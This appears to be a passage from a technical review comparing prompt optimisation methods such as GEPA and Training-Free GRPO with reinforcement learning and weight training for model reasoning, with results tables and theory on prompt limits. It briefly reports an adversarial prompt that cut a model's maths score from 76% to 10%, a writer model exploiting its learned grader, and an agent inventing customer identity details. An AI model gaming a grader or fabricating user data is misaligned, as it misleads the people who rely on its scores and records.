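Stronger models may leave even less room for improvement. *Compile as Hypothesis* (2026) found no gains from four families of prompt-improvement methods on strong reasoning models, and advises against searching for prompts when missing knowledge limits the model. Before collecting critiques, a developer can run a small pilot to see whether the choice of prompt affects scores. The developer writes a few very different prompts, runs each many times on the same questions, and checks whether scores differ more between prompts than between repeated runs of the same prompt.

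### Drawing instructions from all the attempts

Testing is easier with fewer, better candidates. In *Coding Agents are Strong Prompt Optimizers*, Singh, Gautam and colleagues (2026) gave a coding agent running Claude Sonnet 5 the records of 35 to 50 attempts at once and asked it to write a better prompt. The agent wrote programs to count repeated actions, early stops and failures in each category, then read the attempts that stood out in the counts. In one set of records, it found that 123 of 284 calls to a lookup tool were exact duplicates.

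GPT-5.4-mini used the resulting prompts with its reasoning turned off. The baselines were GEPA, which revises prompts from small samples, and SkillOpt, which keeps an edit only if it passes a selection test. The method and both baselines learned from the same tasks.

| Task | Original prompt | Coding agent | SkillOpt | GEPA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld (household tasks) | 56.7 | 83.3 | 68.0 | 74.0 |
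| Customer service, retail | 32.5 | 40.0 | 38.3 | 39.2 |
| Customer service, telecom | 19.2 | 39.2 | 25.8 | 17.5 |
| Spreadsheets | 39.3 | 51.3 | 38.7 | 60.7 |

The coding agent scored highest on three tasks, at a cost of about $1.60 per prompt. Its lead on the retail task is negligible, since each test had only 40 or 50 tasks and a standard error of about 7 points per run. When GEPA and SkillOpt received extra selection questions, GEPA overtook it on retail and SkillOpt overtook it on telecom.

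Singh and colleagues credit the wider view of the records. They argue that a small batch would not reliably reveal a mistake such as inventing a customer's identity details, which occurred in 16 of 50 attempts. A random batch of three would include at least one such attempt 69% of the time, but two or more only 24% of the time, so the mistake could easily look like a one-off. With eight attempts, the chance of seeing it at least twice is about 80%, so the argument is weaker for SkillOpt, whose batches had at least eight. A better example is an action missing from every attempt. Some telecom customers had lost service because of an unpaid bill, and the model did not take the payment in any of the 50 attempts. Only the coding agent's prompt included a rule about taking the payment.

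The method has no acceptance test, so its prompts need the same checks as any others. It was also used on agent tasks, which produce long records with many countable actions. For written reasoning, a model would first have to label each solution, for example by whether it calculates a second percentage from the original amount. Code could then count how often that calculation leads to a wrong answer, as in the price question, or a right one, as in the restaurant bill. The solutions with right answers would give the reflector examples of where the instruction needs an exception.

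## Reasoning accuracy compared with reinforcement learning

Two papers from 2025 report that written instructions do better than reinforcement learning. On mathematics, their results show only that instructions raised accuracy after far fewer attempts. Training the weights led to equal or higher scores when the models were of similar size.

### How GEPA searches for a better prompt

One of the papers introduces GEPA (short for Genetic-Pareto), which several experiments in earlier sections used as a baseline. Agrawal and colleagues designed it for systems with one or more modules, where a module is a model call with its own prompt, such as a generator or a critic. GEPA keeps a pool of candidates. Each candidate is a complete set of prompts for the system, and the pool starts with the original set. The developer supplies questions for writing prompts and a separate selection set. Each round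 then has six steps:

1. GEPA picks a candidate from the pool and one of its modules, taking the modules in turn.
2. The system answers three of the writing questions with that candidate's prompts.
3. A feedback function scores each attempt and adds a comment, such as the error message from a program that crashed.
4. A reflector reads the module's prompt, the attempts, the scores and the comments, and writes a new prompt for that module only.
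5. The system answers the same three questions again, and GEPA discards the new prompt unless the average score rises.
6. A prompt that passes joins the pool, and the system answers the whole selection set with it.

When the rollout budget runs out, GEPA returns the candidate with the highest average on the selection set. Its reflector rewrites a whole prompt rather than maintaining a list of separate entries like ACE's playbook. The reflector's own prompt contains an instruction to include specialised facts about the task and any strategy that should work again.

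"Pareto" refers to how GEPA picks a candidate in step 1. Suppose the original prompt solves only the café question. A new prompt contains the overly broad instruction to always take the second percentage from what the first leaves, so it solves the price and salary questions but gets the café question wrong. A search that always continued from the prompt with the best average would build only on the new one. GEPA keeps every candidate that is best on at least one selection question, then removes any that another candidate equals or beats on every question and beats on at least one. It picks randomly among the rest, with probability proportional to the number of questions on which each is best. It would therefore continue from the original prompt a third of the time, which gives it another chance to find an instruction with the right condition.

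Agrawal and colleagues tested this rule on four tasks, none of which was mathematics. The average score rose from 48.8 to 61.3 with GEPA's rule, but only to 54.9 when the search always continued from the best candidate.

### GEPA and GRPO on six tasks

The main comparison used Qwen3 8B, a small open model, in every module. GRPO ran for 500 training steps, each with four questions and 12 attempts per question, totaling 24,000 rollouts. GEPA used between 1,839 and 7,051 rollouts, depending on the task.

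| Task | Original prompts | GRPO | GEPA | GEPA's lead over GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA (questions that need several Wikipedia articles) | 42.33 | 43.33 | 62.33 | +19.00 |
| HoVer (finding the articles needed to check a claim) | 35.33 | 38.67 | 52.33 | +13.66 |
| PUPA (removing private details) | 80.82 | 86.66 | 91.85 | +5.19 |
| IFBench (following instructions) | 36.90 | 35.88 | 38.61 | +2.73 |
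| LiveBench-Math | 48.70 | 51.26 | 51.95 | +0.69 |
| AIME-2025 | 27.33 | 38.00 | 32.00 | −6.00 |
| Reported average | 45.23 | 48.91 | 54.85 | +5.94 |

Agrawal and colleagues summarise this in the version published at ICLR 2026 as an average lead for GEPA of 6 percentage points, and up to 19. More than 90% of the total lead comes from HotpotQA and HoVer. On the other four tasks, GEPA leads by an average of less than one point.

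HotpotQA and HoVer both require the system to search Wikipedia several times, and the feedback function named the relevant articles that it had not yet found. The reflector could therefore work out what a good search looks like, whereas GRPO learned only from a score. For example, the GPT-4.1 Mini prompt for the second HotpotQA search includes advice to look for a linked topic that the first article leaves out, instead of rephrasing the question. If the first article gives the population of a parish and the question is about the wider region, the next search should target the region. This advice is useful for searching, but it doesn't show that instructions also improve multi-step calculation more than training does.

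GRPO did slightly better than GEPA on mathematics overall. Average accuracy across AIME and LiveBench-Math rose from 38.0% with the original prompt to 42.0% with GEPA and 44.6% with GRPO. On AIME, the model answered each of the 30 problems five times and got 41 of 150 answers right with the original prompt, 48 with GEPA and 57 with GRPO. With only 30 problems, a difference of nine answers is too small to show which method is better. On LiveBench-Math, GEPA led GRPO by less than one question out of about 123.

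GRPO improved accuracy on AIME even though the training set contained only 45 problems, from earlier years. The 24,000 rollouts amount to more than 500 attempts at each problem, yet what the model learned carried over to the new competition.

A stronger GRPO run might have changed the results on the other tasks. The main comparison used LoRA, which trains small added matrices instead of all the weights, with a rank of 16. Agrawal and colleagues also trained all the weights on a shorter version of HoVer and found a similar gap, but they didn't repeat this on mathematics. They tried several values for the main training settings, which makes a badly tuned run less likely. However, they note that recent GRPO work uses up to hundreds of thousands of rollouts. GRPO gained one point on HotpotQA and lost one on IFBench, which suggests that 24,000 rollouts, or this form of training, didn't suit every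 task.

The table gives one score for each method and task, without error bars, so we don't know how much the scores would change with another search or training run. Results from a variant of GEPA give some idea of how much they could vary. This variant sometimes combines prompts from different candidates, such as the generator prompt from one and the critic prompt from another. With Qwen3 8B, it raised the HotpotQA score to 64.33 but lowered the IFBench score from 38.61 to 28.23, well below the original prompt's 36.90.

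### GEPA's prompts on other models

GEPA also raised GPT-4.1 Mini's average on the same six tasks from 53.03 to 65.22, and its AIME score from 49.33 to 59.33. Agrawal and colleagues then gave GPT-4.1 Mini the unchanged prompts that GEPA had written for Qwen3 8B. The average was 62.03, 9 points higher than with its original prompts.

But about half of that gain came from HotpotQA alone. On mathematics, the transferred prompts helped much less than those written for GPT-4.1 Mini itself:

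| GPT-4.1 Mini | Original prompt | Prompt written for Qwen3 8B | Prompt written for GPT-4.1 Mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME-2025 | 49.33 | 52.67 | 59.33 |
| LiveBench-Math | 58.20 | 59.31 | 64.13 |

*Beyond the Answer* (2026) also found that GEPA's prompts did not transfer well between models. A prompt written with DeepSeek-V3.2 worked best on that model, where it scored 100% on a set of algebra questions. On Claude Sonnet 4.6, a hand-written prompt to reason step by step beat it on algebra and science questions. A team that changes its model should therefore run the search again, or at least retest the old prompt.

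*Understanding When Reflective Prompt and Skill Optimization Helps* (Giummarra, Baglieri and colleagues, October 2026) tested GEPA on two newer models that reason before answering, with Claude Opus 4.8 as the reflector. It compared GEPA's prompts with a one-line prompt and a more careful prompt written by a person, using 250 competition problems from MATH-500 and 500 HotpotQA questions. The HotpotQA scores measure how many words an answer shares with the correct one.

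| Model and task | One-line prompt | GEPA | Hand-written prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Flash, MATH-500 | 85.2 | 90.8 | 87.2 |
| Qwen3.8-27B, MATH-500 | 82.8 | 90.4 | 86.8 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash, HotpotQA | 81.5 | 80.9 | 79.4 |
| Qwen3.8-27B, HotpotQA | 82.2 | 82.2 | 79.7 |

The maths gains are statistically significant for both models, even after correcting for multiple comparisons. This is good evidence that GEPA can still raise the maths scores of capable reasoning models, but the experiment included no GRPO training for comparison.

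DeepSeek's gain came mainly from how it formatted its answers. GEPA's prompt told the model to write only the boxed answer, to give exact values instead of decimals, and to write multiple-choice answers in a set format. The share of answers that the scoring program could read rose from 90.4% to 94.0%, which could account for up to 3.6 of the 5.6 points gained. Giummarra and colleagues classify Qwen's gain as an improvement in correctness. GEPA's prompt produced 22 recoveries and 3 regressions, and intermediate algebra accounted for 15 of the net gain of 19.

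GEPA's large gain on HotpotQA disappeared. For Qwen, GEPA selected the prompt it had started with. In this version of the task, the model didn't need to search because it received ten paragraphs that included the two it needed. Although both models were also much stronger than Qwen3 8B, the result fits the view that GEPA's biggest lead over GRPO came from better searches for relevant paragraphs.

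### Training-Free GRPO

The other comparison comes from *Training-Free Group Relative Policy Optimization*, whose method keeps GRPO's groups of attempts but stores the lessons in a prompt. A frozen model makes five attempts at each of 100 maths problems, with the current instruction list in its prompt, and a program marks them against the known answers. The model then summarises each attempt. It reads the five summaries and the instruction list, explains why some attempts succeeded and others failed, and writes a short lesson.

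After all 100 problems, the model uses the lessons to add, delete or modify instructions, or leaves the list as it is. It goes through this process three times, so the list changes in only three large updates, based on 1,500 attempts. This avoids the constant rewriting that damaged other lists.

The method skips any problem that all five attempts solve or all five miss. It therefore gives up one advantage of written feedback over GRPO, the ability to explain a mistake that every attempt shares.

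The test covered AIME 2024 and AIME 2025, with 32 answers to each problem. Every row except the last used DeepSeek-V3.1-Terminus. "With tools" means the model could run code.

| Setting | AIME 2024 before | AIME 2024 after | AIME 2025 before | AIME 2025 after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without tools | 68.6 | 72.6 | 52.9 | 54.0 |
| With tools | 80.0 | 82.7 | 67.9 | 73.3 |
| With tools, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp | 71.0 | 73.1 | 61.8 | 63.2 |

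All six scores rose by 1.1 to 5.4 points, although each set contains only 30 problems. The model also made fewer tool calls as the list improved, apparently because the instructions helped it avoid unnecessary calls.

The ablations used the version with tools:

| Version | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| No instructions | 80.0 | 67.9 |
| Instructions that the model wrote without attempting any problems | 79.8 | 67.3 |
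| One attempt per problem instead of five | 80.4 | 69.3 |
| Five attempts, without known answers | 80.7 | 68.9 |
| Full method | 82.7 | 73.3 |

Instructions written without seeing any attempts didn't help, so the benefit doesn't come just from adding more advice to the prompt. By contrast, Melcer and colleagues found that rewriting a prompt without seeing any questions could help.

Without known answers, the model could only compare its attempts with one another and, in effect, trust the majority. The gain shrank from 2.7 points to 0.7 on AIME 2024 and from 5.4 to 1.0 on AIME 2025, so known answers account for most of the improvement. The paper nevertheless calls the results without them impressive and takes them as a sign of robustness. Comparing several attempts mattered about as much as known answers, since the gains were 0.4 and 1.4 points with only one attempt per problem.

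*Youtu-Agent* (2025), a later report on the software that includes this method, gives the same AIME scores. It describes the same experiment, so it isn't a replication.

### A large frozen model against small trained ones

The paper reports that its method beats models trained with reinforcement learning, at a cost of about $18 instead of $10,000. The scores are correct, but the method uses a frozen DeepSeek model with 671 billion parameters, while the trained models have 32 billion. DeepSeek scored 80.0% on AIME 2024 without any learned instructions, and the best trained model scored 67.0%, so the instructions did not determine which model scored higher.

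The paper's own results for models with 32 billion parameters are more informative. All of them could use tools.

| Model and method | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | Cost of learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B, no instructions | 29.1 | 19.5 | – |
| Qwen3-32B, Training-Free GRPO | 33.5 | 25.4 | about $4 |
| Qwen2.5-32B, no training | 29.6 | 23.1 | – |
| Qwen2.5-32B, ZeroTIR | 56.7 | 33.3 | about $20,000 |
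| Qwen2.5-32B, SimpleTIR | 59.9 | 49.2 | about $20,000 |
| Qwen2.5-32B, AFM | 66.7 | 59.8 | about $10,000 |
| Qwen2.5-32B, ReTool | 67.0 | 49.3 | about $10,000 |

Starting scores on AIME 2024 were almost the same, but instructions added 4.4 points while reinforcement learning added 27 to 37. On AIME 2025, instructions added 5.9 points and reinforcement learning added 10 to 37. The models were not identical, and Qwen3 ran with its extended reasoning turned off. The trained models typically learned from thousands of problems rather than the 100 used for the instructions, and ReTool used PPO rather than GRPO. The gap on AIME 2024 is still too large for these differences to explain all of it.

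The paper doesn't compare ordinary GRPO and Training-Free GRPO on the same model with the same 100 problems, so it can't show which method makes better use of a small training set.

Model size alone doesn't determine how much instructions help. Qwen2.5-72B is larger than the two 32-billion-parameter models, but it started at 13.5% on AIME 2024 and gained only 1.4 points. In a web-search test, QwQ-32B scored 27.5% without instructions and 25.5% with them, and the paper suggests that a model must already be capable to benefit from instructions. This is plausible, but the test had only 51 questions, so the drop represents one fewer correct answer.

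### Fewer attempts or a higher final score

Both papers make a strong case for using instructions when each attempt takes a lot of resources. On Agrawal and colleagues' six tasks, GEPA matched GRPO's best score on the questions used to select candidates after 243 to 1,179 rollouts. Most of those rollouts served only to score candidates. GEPA reached its best results with 79 to 737 rollouts on the questions the reflector used to write instructions.

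Sample efficiency, or how much a method learns from each attempt, is a different measure from final accuracy. On AIME, GEPA matched GRPO on the selection questions with about a twentieth of the rollouts or fewer, but GRPO scored higher on the test. The best-known figure for GEPA, "35x fewer" rollouts, fits IFBench, where GEPA found its best prompt after 678 rollouts, but the GRPO run used for comparison had made the model slightly worse on that task.

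In *Prompt Driven Exploration* (2026), varying the prompts during GRPO training sped up learning without raising the final score. Qwen3-4B reached 48.9% on AIME 2026 after the first of three stages, compared with 45.8% for GRPO alone, but both finished at 53.3%. Other ways of combining prompt changes with GRPO may raise the final score, and *P^2O* (2026) reports a score 21.5 points above GRPO's on AIME 2024.

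The cheapest method to set up is not always the cheapest to run. *Training-Free Group Relative Policy Optimization* puts the running cost at about 2 cents per problem for DeepSeek with instructions and half a cent for the trained ReTool model. At those prices, ReTool's extra training cost pays for itself after

$$\frac{10{,}000 - 18}{0.020 - 0.005} \approx 665{,}000 \text{ problems}$$

This assumes that the trained model's graphics cards are always busy, and it doesn't account for DeepSeek's higher accuracy. A team with a few thousand questions to answer should start with instructions, while one with millions may have reason to train a smaller model.

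Instructions are also easier to confine to one type of task, because a frozen model can switch instruction lists. After training in mathematics, ReTool scored 18.3% on the web-search test, compared with 31.9% for the same model without that training.

### Why prompts may have a lower ceiling

An instruction can make a model more likely to use a method it has already learned. If the model hasn't learned a suitable method, or can't carry one out reliably, a better prompt may not help. Three lines of theory make this idea more precise, though all of them simplify how large models work.

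#### Choosing among learned behaviours

Genewein, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning*, treat a trained model as a collection of predictors, one for each kind of task $\tau$ that it met in training. In simplified form, its prediction is a weighted average:

$$P(\text{next token} \mid \text{text}) = \sum_{\tau} P(\text{next token} \mid \text{text}, \tau)\; P(\tau \mid \text{text})$$

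A prompt is evidence about the kind of task, $\tau$, so it changes the weights $P(\tau \mid \text{text})$ on the predictors, while training can change the predictors themselves.

Suppose a model gives a weight of 0.4 to applying percentages one after another and 0.6 to treating them as cancelling out. If the instruction about successive percentages is 20 times as likely to appear before a solution of the first kind, the weight of the correct method rises to

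$$\frac{0.4 \times 20}{0.4 \times 20 + 0.6 \times 1} \approx 0.93$$

That is a large improvement from one sentence. But if the correct method started with a weight of zero, no instruction could raise it.

Genewein and colleagues tested the theory with small networks that predicted coin flips. Each training sequence came from a coin with a randomly chosen chance of heads. After $h$ heads in $n$ flips, the best estimate of the chance that the next flip is heads is $(h+1)/(n+2)$. A long prompt sequence with 20% heads can therefore prepare the network for a coin that lands heads 20% of the time. With 20 heads in 100 flips, the estimate is $21/102$, or about 0.21.

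No prompt prepares the network well when half the coins land heads 20% of the time and the other half 80%. A prompt with 20 heads in 100 flips commits it to 20%, and one with 50 heads commits it to 50%, which is wrong for both kinds of coin. Updating the weights solved the problem, but even prompts made of freely chosen numbers instead of ordinary tokens did not, although they worked better than text in other tests.

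#### What a prompt can't change inside the network

A different limit comes from the structure of the network. Language models are usually transformers, in which each position in the text takes a weighted average of information from other positions. These weights are called attention. Petrov, Torr and Bibi (2024), in *When Do Prompting and Prefix-Tuning Work?*, show what happens in the first such layer when someone adds a prompt. If position $i$ gives attention $A_{ij}$ to position $j$, and a one-token prompt takes a share $a_i$, the new attention is

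$$A'_{ij} = (1 - a_i)\,A_{ij}$$

Suppose a position gives 0.6 of its attention to the number 50 and 0.2 to the number 40. A prompt that takes half of the position's attention reduces these shares to 0.3 and 0.1, but the ratio between them is still three to one, whereas a weight update could reverse it.

Petrov and colleagues tested this on small transformers that worked with lists of digits. They used prefixes, which are learned numbers inserted at every layer. A prefix can do anything a text prompt can, so if no prefix can solve a task, no text prompt can either.

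| What the model had learned | New task | Accuracy with a prefix | Accuracy after a weight update |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting in ascending order | Sorting in descending order | 0% | 85% |
| Sorting both ways, adding 1, adding 2 | Any one of these four | 90% to 98% | High |
| The same four tasks | Sorting in ascending order, then adding 1 | 93% | Not reported |
| The same four tasks | Counting how often each digit occurs | 0% | 92% |

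The prefix could select a skill or combine two, but it couldn't add a new one. The weight update in the last row was a LoRA with exactly as many trainable parameters as the prefix, so parameter count doesn't explain the difference.

The results may not fully apply to large models. A prompt can indirectly change attention in later layers by changing the information those layers receive. A language model can also write out intermediate results, such as the 40 dollars, and use them in its next step, whereas the sorting models had to give the answer at once. Petrov and colleagues don't settle how far the limits apply to large models, which have learned so many skills that combining them may be enough to answer most questions.

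#### Too few prompts for every possible task

There are also fewer short prompts than possible tasks. Petrov and colleagues give a simple example where the prompt, the question and the answer are one token each. With a vocabulary of ten tokens, there are $10^{10}$ ways to assign an answer to every question but only ten prompts, so the prompts can't produce most of these assignments.

Yu, Liu and colleagues (2026) extend this to longer texts in *On the Capability and Limitation of Hard Prompt*, proving that no fixed transformer can solve every possible task with a text prompt of reasonable length. Prompts much shorter than the task usually add little, and extremely long ones can lead the model to give the same answer to different questions. Other researchers have proved that a transformer can carry out any computation with a suitable prompt, but they chose the network's weights to make this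 possible, whereas a developer has to work with the weights the model already has.

These theorems allow arbitrary answers, but real questions are more regular. For example, a single sentence can cover every question about successive percentages. Two other results seem more relevant to instruction lists. The number of sample questions has to grow roughly in proportion to a prompt's length for its score on them to hold for new questions. Finding the best prompt is also NP-hard, meaning no known method can do it efficiently in every case. A disappointing GEPA score may therefore mean that the search missed a better prompt, not that the model had reached its limit.

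#### Evidence from trained models

Experiments with language models fit the idea that prompts mostly bring out existing abilities. *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data* (2026) adapted GEPA to choose the opening words of answers from two base models, which had not yet been trained to follow instructions. GEPA found openings of 9 and 64 tokens that told the model to reason, and both improved scores on MATH-500. Shorter cues, found without using correct answers, scored higher than GEPA's openings on all three benchmarks. GEPA ran only once for each model, but a few tokens chosen without correct answers are unlikely to have taught a model new mathematics.

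*When Reasoning Narrows the Move* (2026) applied GEPA to Qwen3-8B's play at noughts and crosses. The model became stronger but much more predictable. In 200 games against one opponent, it played 96 different complete games with the original prompt and only six with the new one. It still fell well short of a simple reference player, and the paper concludes that closing the gap would require updating the model's weights.

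A prompt can also prevent a model from using an ability. Agrawal and colleagues reversed GEPA's goal and searched for a prompt that would make GPT-5 Mini fail. The resulting prompt included a few irrelevant facts, such as that honey never spoils, and a strict rule about the answer format. It lowered the model's score on AIME-2025 from 76% to 10%, mostly because the model copied the answer placeholder instead of filling it in. Large gains from a better prompt may sometimes mean that the original prompt was holding the model back.

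Reinforcement learning may itself work partly by selection. If a model solves a problem with probability $q$ on each attempt, its chance of solving it at least once in $k$ attempts is

$$1 - (1-q)^k$$

If a model has a $q = 0.02$ chance of solving a problem on each independent attempt, it has a 2% chance of solving it in one attempt and over a 99% chance of solving it at least once in 256. Training that raises $q$ can therefore look like a new ability when the model gets one attempt, but much less so when it gets many. *Unveiling Implicit Advantage Symmetry* (2026) reports this pattern. GRPO raised a model's single-attempt score on AIME 2025 from 6.1% to 10.3%, but with the largest number of attempts, the model solved 46.7% of the problems both before and after training. On another set, with many attempts, the model solved every problem before training but only 92.5% afterward.

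Training may still allow a higher maximum accuracy on single attempts, even if it teaches the model no new methods, because it can adjust the probability of each step in each context. A single prompt has to serve every question, and Gao and colleagues found that different prompts worked best on different AIME problems.

In *Sharpen Without Search* (2026), GRPO raised a model's single-attempt score on AIME from 4.17% to 10.83%, and a method that used no correct answers reached the same score. One of the trained models solved 31.67% of the problems within four attempts, compared with 13.33% for the untrained model. It seems to have gained the ability to solve new problems, but four attempts are too few to show that the untrained model couldn't solve them. If the untrained model had a 2% chance of solving a problem on each attempt, it would fail all four attempts 92% of the time.

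## Putting the same feedback into the weights, or using both

The record of the price question can also train a model. A training example pairs a text that the model reads with a text that it learns to write, and the same record can supply both in several ways:

| Training method | The model reads | The model learns to write |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation | The price question | A correct solution, ending in 48 dollars |
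| Critique | The question and the answer of 50 dollars | The critique: the second 20% applies to 40 dollars |
| Critique and revision | The question and the answer of 50 dollars | The critique, then a new solution ending in 48 dollars |
| Context distillation | The price question | The solution it wrote when its prompt contained the percentage instruction |

### Learning to write critiques

Wang, Yue and Chen (2025), in *Critique Fine-Tuning*, trained models on critiques alone. They took 50,000 questions, mostly on maths and science, with answers of uneven quality from educational websites. GPT-4o wrote a critique of each answer and judged about 56% of the answers correct. For a question $x$, an answer $y$ and a critique $c$, training maximises

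$$\log P_\theta(c \mid x, y)$$

The model is trained only to critique solutions but is tested on solving problems. The table gives the average accuracy on six maths benchmarks for three 7-billion-parameter models that had not been trained to follow instructions.

| Model | Before training | Imitating the original answers | Imitating GPT-4o's answers | Writing critiques |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Math-7B | 20.3 | 16.1 | 24.0 | 27.5 |
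| Qwen2.5-7B | 37.4 | 20.2 | 36.8 | 48.6 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 37.8 | 35.1 | 50.4 | 57.1 |

The fairest comparison is between training on critiques and training on GPT-4o's answers, because both used the same questions and the same teacher. Training on critiques scored 3.5 to 11.8 points higher. Longer training texts don't explain the difference, since a version with shorter critiques still scored 55.2% on the last model.

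Some of GPT-4o's critiques were wrong. Critiques from the weaker GPT-4o mini lowered the last model's score to 52.0%, which is still higher than the score from imitation. A false critique probably does less harm in training data than in an instruction list, because it is one example among 50,000 rather than a rule in every prompt.

Wang and colleagues also compared their method with SimpleRL, an open reinforcement learning recipe. On five benchmarks, SimpleRL reached 50.9% after 1,152 GPU hours, and critique training reached 50.2% after 8 GPU hours, not counting GPT-4o's work. Critique training took far less training time to reach a similar score, but it depends on a stronger model to write the critiques.

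### Learning to critique and revise

A model trained this way doesn't necessarily become a good reviser. Xu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Double-Checker*, point out that its accuracy fell when it criticised and revised its own answers. They wanted a model that could fill all three roles, so they built training examples in four steps:

1. A strong model answers a question whose correct answer is known.
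2. A critic, told whether the answer is right, explains what is wrong with it and suggests a fix.
3. If the answer was wrong, a reviser uses the critique to solve the problem again. The example is kept only if the new answer is correct.
4. Ordinary questions with solutions go into the same training set, so that the model can still answer directly.

This produced just 1,730 examples, written by DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-235B. The trained models were smaller versions of DeepSeek-R1 that already reasoned at length. Before training, the 7B model never wrote an informative critique when asked to check its own solutions, and the 32B model did so in only 8.5% of cases.

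| Model and test | Before training | Same questions, no critiques | With critiques and revisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7B, AIME 2024 | 56.7 | 57.1 | 66.4 |
| 7B, AIME 2025 | 43.7 | 43.3 | 48.1 |
| 7B, average of five benchmarks | 51.1 | 53.9 | 61.9 |
| 32B, AIME 2024 | 72.1 | 74.6 | 79.8 |
| 32B, AIME 2025 | 54.4 | 60.4 | 68.6 |
| 32B, average of five benchmarks | 64.3 | 71.6 | 75.4 |

Much of the 7B model's average gain comes from GPQA, where its score rose from 20.7% to 44.4%. GPQA questions have four options, so the starting score was below the 25% expected from guessing, and some of the gain may come from finishing answers or formatting them properly. On the four maths benchmarks, the average rose by 7.6 points, which is 4.9 points more than with the same questions and no critiques.

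The smaller model needed the revision loop to benefit. On AIME 2024, its first answers were right 57.3% of the time, hardly better than before training, and three rounds of revision raised this to about 66%. Revision also increased its output per problem from 13,500 to 24,900 tokens. The 32B model's first answers had already improved to 77.7% accuracy, so most of its gain didn't depend on revision.

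Both methods teach a general skill, criticism, and not a particular lesson such as the one about successive percentages.

### Learning to do without the instructions

Context distillation starts from an instruction that already works. The model answers questions with the instruction $c$ in its prompt, and training then makes the same answers more likely when the model sees only the question $x$. If training succeeds, the model behaves as though it had read the instruction, which no longer takes up tokens in the prompt.

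Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *P2O*, use this to help GRPO with questions on which all or nearly all attempts fail. Their system marks a question as hard if at most one of six attempts succeeds, and uses GEPA to search for prompts that help on those questions. During the next pass through the training set, the model attempts the hard questions with these prompts, but the update treats each attempt $y$ as an answer to the bare question:

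$$A(x,y)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x), \qquad y \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid c, x)$$

Here $\pi_\theta$ is the model, $A$ is the advantage and $\nabla_\theta$ is the gradient with respect to the weights. GRPO gets no signal when all four answers to the price question are 50 dollars. If the percentage instruction changes two of them to 48, those two correct answers get an advantage of 1 and the two wrong ones get −1.

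An answer written with a prompt may contain phrases that make no sense without it. The system therefore ignores any token unless the ratio of its probabilities with and without the prompt is between 0.01 and 10. This filter added 2.4 to 3.4 points with the 8B model.

The table gives average accuracy on six maths benchmarks after training on 5,000 problems from one of two collections. GRPO with eight attempts per question used about as many total attempts as the full method.

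| Model and training problems | Before training | GRPO, six attempts | GRPO, eight attempts | GRPO with distilled prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, DeepMath | 45.9 | 54.8 | 54.9 | 63.0 |
| Qwen3-4B, DeepScaler | 45.9 | 60.5 | 56.4 | 64.7 |
| Qwen3-8B, DeepMath | 47.0 | 59.2 | – | 64.0 |
| Qwen3-8B, DeepScaler | 47.0 | 61.7 | – | 65.6 |

On DeepScaler, GRPO scored 4 points lower with eight attempts than with six, so training runs may vary by several points. But the distilled prompts helped in every row, and when Lu and colleagues used 10,000 problems.

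In one ablation, the model trained on text that still included the prompts. Tested without prompts, it scored 55.6%, compared with 65.2% for the distilled version and 60.5% for ordinary GRPO, apparently because it had come to rely on them. Training a model with an instruction list in place and later deleting the list could lower its performance in the same way.

Prompt quality also mattered. When a single round of reflection replaced GEPA's search, the scores were 50.4% and 47.8%, below GRPO on both collections. So instructions need testing before distillation as much as before use in a prompt. Surprisingly, prompts from the model's own reflections worked better than those from a stronger model, Kimi-K2, perhaps because they were easier for the model to learn from.

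### Feedback on work with no right answer

Critiques can also train the grader that supplies the rewards. In *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*, Ye and Benton (2026) studied tasks with no answer key, where expert comments are valuable but scarce. Qwen3-8B wrote short stories and Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote plans for AI alignment experiments. A stronger Claude model stood in for the human expert.

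The expert writes comments and a score for a sample of the writer model's work. A grader model about as capable as the writer learns to reproduce both, and GRPO then trains the writer using the grader's scores as the reward. The writer eventually produces work that the grader scores highly but the expert would not, so the expert comments on fresh samples and the grader is trained again.

If $s_0$ is the expert's average score before training, $s_{\max}$ the score after training directly on the expert's scores, and $s$ the score with a given method, the share of the possible gain is

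$$\frac{s - s_0}{s_{\max} - s_0}$$

| Method | Stories | Research plans |
|---|---|---|
| Improve the writer's prompt from the feedback | 0% | 25% |
| Train the writer against a grader that has seen no feedback | 8% | 39% |
| Put the feedback in the grader's prompt | up to 35% | up to 35% |
| Train the grader on the feedback | 80% to 100% | 100% |

For stories, training the grader recovered about 80% of the gain with up to 20 times fewer expert judgments than direct training, and all of it with 3 times fewer. For research plans, it recovered the full gain with 10 times fewer judgments. A grader trained on the expert's scores without the comments was easier to exploit.

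These results favour weight updates over prompts, but they concern a model's judgment of quality, not reasoning accuracy. They matter most to teams that can't check answers automatically.

### Context, weights or both

The most direct comparison of the two routes is the November 2026 study by Mirtaheri and colleagues. They used one model, Qwen3.5-9B with its extended reasoning turned off, on 109 tasks from four environments:

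- 22 bugs in xarray, a Python library
- 21 tasks in AppWorld that involve files
- 22 measurements in ScienceWorld, a simulated laboratory
- 44 faulty queries to one financial database.

The agent worked through each environment's tasks in five random orders. It made 16 attempts at each task, and only these counted towards its score. It then learned from them, made 16 more and learned from those too before moving on. The score therefore measures how much earlier tasks helped with new ones.

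For learning in context, the prompt contained past attempts in full, including the environment's responses and the final feedback, up to about 76,000 tokens. Mirtaheri and colleagues tried four policies, which included either the best attempt from each round or only successful attempts, and either dropped the oldest attempts or stopped adding new ones when the prompt was full. The best policy included one success per task and stopped adding attempts when the prompt was full.

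To update the weights, they trained a LoRA with either GRPO or SDPO, a form of self-distillation. In SDPO, a copy of the model also gets a successful attempt or the feedback as extra context, and the model learns to match the copy's predictions without that context. This resembles context distillation, except that the extra context is hindsight about one task rather than a general instruction.

The table shows the percentage of attempts that succeeded. The rows with past attempts use the best policy.

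| What the agent learned with | xarray | AppWorld | ScienceWorld | Database | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 13.4 | 57.7 | 15.6 | 28.5 | 28.8 |
| SDPO | 16.8 | 44.8 | 19.2 | 27.8 | 27.1 |
| GRPO | 21.8 | 61.3 | 31.8 | 33.1 | 37.0 |
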